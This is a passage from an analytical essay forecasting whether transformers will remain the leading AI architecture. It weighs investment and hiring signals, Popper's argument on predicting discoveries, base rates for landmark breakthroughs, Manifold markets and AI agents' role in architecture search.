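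*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, counts investment among the better forecasting signals because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". That seems fair for predicting whether AI companies will have more chips next year. Investment is less useful for predicting which design will win, because investors can make money on average from bets that will each probably fail.

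Investors valued AMI at about $4.5 billion in March, including the new money. Suppose it would be worth $500 billion if LeCun were right and nothing if he were wrong. Ignoring later share issues and the years of waiting, investors would break even on average if he had a 0.9% chance of being right (4.5/500). If success were worth $50 billion, they would need a 9% chance. The valuation alone therefore doesn't show whether investors believe in world models or consider them a long shot.

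Some investors back rival ideas. Nvidia has invested in both AMI and Ineffable, Sequoia in both Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes, and Google in Ineffable while continuing to develop Gemini. Some are betting on the founder as much as the method. A manager at Sovereign AI, the British fund, said one reason for its investment in Ineffable was that very few founders could credibly attempt such a project.

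AMI, Ineffable, Flapping Airplanes, Adaption Labs and NeoCognition have together raised about $2.4 billion. OpenAI alone spent about $34 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Huxiu cites. Much of OpenAI's spending went to things other than research, but the difference suggests that the industry still puts most of its money into the present paradigm.

Hiring is a little closer to the decision about what to build, because the people a company employs affect what it can build. On 17 June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, announced that he was leaving Google for OpenAI, where he would lead architecture research. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and his team back (Dey and Cai, 2026, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*).

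Shopifreaks' *OpenAI hires Google DeepMind researcher Noam Shazeer away from Google* (2026), summarising The Information, describes Shazeer's job as working on new architectures and developing the transformer itself, so the hire doesn't show that OpenAI is about to abandon the transformer. It may still be evidence of a change. Suppose a company that plans a radical change is twice as likely to make such a hire as one that doesn't. A forecaster who had put the chance of a radical change at 20% should then raise it to 33%, but the hire doesn't indicate which new architecture to expect.

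Departures are also ambiguous evidence, because people move for money and status as well as ideas. In September, Fortune (2026) described a wave of prominent researchers leaving Google DeepMind for rival companies. If Tworek is right that OpenAI had no room for his research, his departure also suggests that the largest laboratories plan to stay with the present paradigm for a while.

### Popper's argument

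In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because it depends strongly on what people will come to know, and nobody can predict that by rational methods. Describing a future discovery in full amounts to making it, so anyone who had predicted the transformer in 2015, including its equations, would have invented it that year.

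Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI, writing that predicting the changes due to "true" paradigm shifts is "near impossible". They mean completely new architectures or optimisation methods, rather than extensions of the present approach that many researchers already work on. Yet they also name some candidates, including pretraining based on reinforcement learning, explicit world models, and chips that imitate neurons. Silver and LeCun are working on something close to the first two.

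The claim is therefore right about some shifts and too strong for others. Popper's argument applies to discoveries that nobody has made. People can still predict the adoption of a published idea, and winning designs have often been published years before they were widely adopted. Mixture-of-experts dates from 1991 but became standard in large open models more than thirty years later. Dai and Le published their recipe for pretraining on text five years before GPT-3, and chain-of-thought prompting was over two years old when OpenAI released o1. The same will be true if one of the current bets succeeds, since LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022 and DeepMind's self-taught Go program dates from 2017.

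So part of the task is to choose among known candidates, which is easier than inventing them but still hard. By 2023, Gwern had collected dozens of proposals for attention that uses less compute. A forecaster with 50 candidates and no way to rank them could give each at most 2%. The examples above are also all ideas that succeeded, and a forecaster in 1991 had no obvious reason to pick mixture-of-experts over the many ideas from that year that failed. The transformer was too new to have been on such a list, so even a long list needs to leave some probability for unlisted designs.

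The word "true" also makes the claim hard to test. If LeCun's approach takes over in 2029, people could call it a paradigm shift that he predicted, or say it wasn't a true shift because so many had seen it coming. It would be better to define a true shift now, for example by whether the best general-purpose model of 2030 learned mainly from something other than predicting human-made data.

The timing of a paradigm shift may be somewhat easier to predict than its content. Genewein and colleagues expect shifts to come when extensions of the present approach reach their limits. Scott Alexander likewise argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, that leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If progress stalled, he expects them to spend a few months trying proposals they already have. Forecasters could therefore watch for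 a slowdown, though they can't see most of the proposals inside the laboratories.

### A base rate for landmarks

Popper's argument also allows us to predict that something important will be discovered, without saying what. Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought with longer computation per answer in 2024.

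Four of these fall between 2010 and 2024. Counted over the sixteen years to 2026, that is 0.25 a year. If landmarks arrive independently at a constant average rate r, the chance of at least one in the next T years is

1 − e^(−rT)

For four years this gives 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a landmark.

| Landmarks counted | Number and period | Rate per year | Chance of another within four years |
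|---|---|---|---|
| The four since 2010 | 4 in 16 years | 0.25 | 63% |
| The same, leaving out deep learning | 3 in 16 years | 0.19 | 53% |
| Deep learning and transformers | 2 in 16 years | 0.125 | 39% |
| All six | 6 in about 76 years | 0.08 | 27% |
| Transformers only | 1 in 16 years | 0.06 | 22% |

The 53% is probably fairer than the 63%, because a period that starts in the year of a landmark must contain at least one. Four events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if nobody disputed the list, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.64 a year, which gives a four-year chance between 24% and 92%.

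Alexander estimates the chance of a new landmark from the time since the last comparable one, using the same rule of thumb that served as a benchmark for the transformer wager. Nine years after the transformer, the rule gives a 25% chance of something equally important within three years and 31% within four. Sixteen years after deep learning, it gives a 20% chance of something as important as deep learning within four years. He thinks these estimates are too low, because the number of AI researchers is growing and AI will increasingly help them. If the rate of breakthroughs doubled from 0.25 to 0.5 a year, the chance of at least one within four years would rise from 63% to 86%.

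A safety researcher should count the landmarks that would undermine a particular finding. Neither training on human feedback nor long chains of thought changed the architecture much, so a count of new architectures would omit both. But long chains of thought gave overseers something new to monitor, so a researcher who studies monitoring would include them. For that researcher, a rate near the top of the table makes more sense than one near the bottom.

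### Markets on the first general AI

Manifold's market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* fell from 51% on 1 February 2026 to 44% on 23 February. Copies of the page from both dates list a single trade of 100 mana, a tenth of what a new user receives, so the fall may reflect one person's opinion.

The market's criteria count a model as a transformer if attention does more than half the work of passing information between tokens. They include linear attention but exclude state-space models. Kimi K3, which mostly uses linear attention, would qualify, while a very similar model whose developers called those layers "state-space" might not. The market resolves unclear cases by how developers describe the model in their marketing.

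A second market offered more choices. In a copy of Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* from 9 May, nine traders had produced these figures:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Scaling up transformers is enough | 7% |
| Transformers remain central, with added breakthroughs | 50% |
| Another kind of large foundation model | 5% |
| A paradigm shift, such as JEPA | 38% |

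The page contrasts Tworek, who thinks transformers are "pretty clearly not" the last technology of their kind, with Hassabis, who expects AGI to need one or two more breakthroughs but to keep large foundation models as a key component. These figures imply a 57% probability that transformers stay central, close to the first market's estimate. The 7% may be more useful, because it suggests that even people who expect transformers to survive expect something important to change around them. Nine traders are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

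### Whether AI researchers will try stranger designs

AI agents now do some of the research on new models, which could change how many designs developers try. Core Automation is counting on this change and wants to be "the most automated AI lab in the world", starting by automating its own research.

Agents could widen the range of designs that developers adopt by making it cheaper to switch. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that was converted from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In the earlier invented example of a delayed release, halving the $60 million cost of adopting a new design would turn the developer's expected loss of $10 million into an expected gain of $20 million.

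Agents could also keep developers closer to the present design. They make the fastest progress when a quick test shows whether a change helped. Small improvements to a mature design tend to pass such tests, while a new paradigm may need years of work before it beats the old one at anything.

The evidence so far mostly points to refinement of existing designs. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used an automated search that started from the transformer and ended with a better transformer. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to propose, program and test designs. It reports 106 promising designs from 1,773 experiments, all of them forms of linear attention, which the agents had been told to explore. OpenAI's agents do far better at monitoring training runs than at harder engineering tasks, and contribute little to high-level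 planning. Genewein and colleagues' examples include faster matrix multiplication and better chip circuits, which make existing designs cheaper to run.

This evidence doesn't rule out agents finding a new paradigm, because people chose the tasks and search spaces. Human research has also mostly refined existing designs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls about threefold a year, largely through many small changes rather than breakthroughs like the transformer.

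A very wide search can also produce false positives. Suppose agents test 1,000 equally good designs, and luck shifts each score by about one percentage point (one standard deviation). The best score will be about 3.2 points above the average, and the agents will report a breakthrough that doesn't exist. Chance moved scores by more than one point in Allen-Zhu's small models. Developers therefore have to repeat the most promising tests with larger models, and they still have to pay for the chips when agents do the research.

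The largest training runs are almost impossible to repeat. Huxiu's account of Shazeer's career, which draws on a podcast interview with him, describes them as experiments with a sample of one, where researchers watch the results and judge which change made the difference. Agents will therefore probably increase the number of designs that developers try in small models much faster than the number they test at full scale. A leading model with a non-transformer architecture designed by an agent would be strong evidence that the range of designs had widened, but no company has announced one.
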